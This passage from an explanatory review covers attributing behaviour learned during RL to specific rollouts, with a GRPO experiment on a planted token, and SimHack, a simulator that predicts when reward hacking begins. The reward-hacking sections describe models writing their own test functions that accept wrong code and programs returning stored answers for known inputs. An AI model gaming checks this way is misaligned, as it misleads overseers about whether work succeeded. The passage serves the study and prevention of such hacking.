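The RL algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), explains this result. For each prompt, GRPO generates a group of answers, here four, and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 8, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, so the advantages are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. If all four rewards are the same, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The bonus made rewards differ within a group, so steps with bonus rollouts tended to have larger gradients. When Nautiyal compared only early steps with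 non-zero gradients, every method was within 3 points of chance. The rankings had identified the steps in which the model learned something, without identifying which rollouts taught it the behaviour.

A method that searched only recent rollouts found none of the bonus rollouts, because they all came early in training. Hu and colleagues' approach has the same limitation if a developer notices the behaviour long after the model learned it.

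#### Fluency and repeated runs

Nautiyal next computed a separate gradient for each rollout and tested whether the scores could distinguish answers containing QZXBT from others in the same group. The training logs did not include the rollouts' text, so this test used new rollouts from a checkpoint at step 100. By then, 82 to 93% of answers contained the word. An answer without it was unusual for the model, so fluency, measured as the average log-probability of an answer's tokens, was a good predictor by itself. With seed 2, fluency had an AUROC of 0.724, gradient size 0.721 and the best targeted method 0.669.

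After a correction for fluency, the results depended on the seed. The table gives AUROCs with 95% intervals.

| Score based on | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of gradient | 0.49 (0.42 to 0.57) | 0.62 (0.55 to 0.70) | 0.63 (0.57 to 0.69) |
| Size of gradient | 0.73 (0.66 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.43 to 0.62) | 0.74 (0.68 to 0.79) |

Seed 1 alone would suggest that the direction of the gradient identifies the relevant rollouts and its size does not, while seed 0 alone would suggest the reverse. Even generating a new set of rollouts from seed 1's checkpoint reduced 0.62 to 0.53, which is indistinguishable from chance. The intervals don't include this variation because they come from resampling a single set of rollouts.

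#### A signal in the tokens

One result did hold for all three seeds. When Nautiyal took the gradient for only the QZXBT tokens, its cosines with a target built from the same word in the model's real answers were 0.23, 0.11 and 0.30. With a target that placed the word at the start of an otherwise empty reply, they were −0.03, 0.00 and −0.11. Both targets contain the word, so the alignment isn't due only to a shared token. In a long answer, a few relevant tokens contribute little to the total gradient, which is also why Yu and colleagues' scores for invented facts improved so much when they used only the top ten tokens.

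This is promising but not yet a method, because it requires already knowing which tokens carry the behaviour. A text search would find QZXBT immediately, but sycophancy has no such marker. The experiment also covers only one small model, one RL algorithm and one artificial behaviour, and the problem with gradient size may be specific to how GRPO scales rewards. The negative result is still informative, since a single rare word with a concentrated cause should be easy to attribute.

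### Predicting when reward hacking will begin

Rollouts exist only once training is under way, but the developer chooses the prompts, their order and the other settings beforehand. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses these choices to predict reward hacking before a run starts. The models learned to solve programming problems in an environment with a loophole that let them earn full reward by writing their own test function that accepted wrong code. The onset of hacking is the first step at which at least half of the rollouts exploit the loophole.

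SimHack is a simulator that ignores the model's parameters. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities S that a rollout will be correct, a hack or something else. It draws a batch of outcomes from these probabilities and updates them, roughly, by

new S ∝ α × S + β,

where α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies and β adds new ones. Both depend on the batch, so a hack on one prompt can make hacking more likely on others. The researchers fitted the simulator to 10 real runs of a 600-million-parameter Qwen model, then predicted the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight training set-ups.

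SimHack's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of each set-up were off by 23.5%, because onset varies so much between runs. Both approaches had no error on one trivially easy set-up, and SimHack's average error without it is 12.9%. The reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model, so the simulator saves compute after about three candidate set-ups.

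How often a model hacked before RL did not determine when hacking took over. Generating more rollouts per prompt made hacking begin earlier, probably because the model had more chances to discover the loophole, and starting with easy problems tended to have the same effect. Deng and colleagues designed several prompt orders meant to delay hacking and used SimHack to choose four. In real runs, hacking began 96.6% later on average with these four than with four standard orders. They do not report real runs of the designs they passed over, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from selecting with SimHack and how much from the designs themselves.

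SimHack can also rank prompts by how much a hack on one would increase hacking on the others. In a second environment, where models could pass by memorising the visible examples, the top-ranked prompt had produced a program that returned stored answers for three specific inputs. Such programs were much rarer than ordinary mistakes at first but came to dominate training. The ranking looks plausible, but the researchers report no retraining without the top prompts, so the effect of those prompts is unconfirmed. The simulator also needs a detector that labels each hack, and past runs in which hacking occurred, so it can't predict a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has seen.

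### What a developer can do now

Detecting a change in the model does not depend on where the training data came from, so a developer can run the same neutral prompts through each RL checkpoint and measure drift along concept directions, as in SFT. The developer would have to measure the error rates again, because Nghiem and colleagues calibrated and tested their monitor only on SFT runs. During RL, the model also produces thousands of answers that the developer can scan for bad behaviour, as Anthropic did with SAE features.

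Attribution is more realistic for groups of prompts or for the grader than for single rollouts. If the medical assistant starts naming doses too readily during RL, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint and continue training both with and without the questions about children's medicines. Each branch generates its own data, so the comparison includes the effect of removing those questions on later rollouts, which a replay of recorded data would miss. The comparison needs several seeds, since Nautiyal's planted behaviour ended up in 100%, 40% and 70% of test answers under identical settings. Three full runs of each version would take about 300 GPU-hours at Deng and colleagues' 49 GPU-hours per run, and starting from a late checkpoint would take less.

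A gradient score for a single rollout is at best a suggestion about what to read first. It deserves more attention if it beats rankings by gradient size and fluency, and if it holds up across new sets of rollouts. The developer also needs to have saved the text of every rollout during training, because rollouts generated later are not the ones the model learned from.
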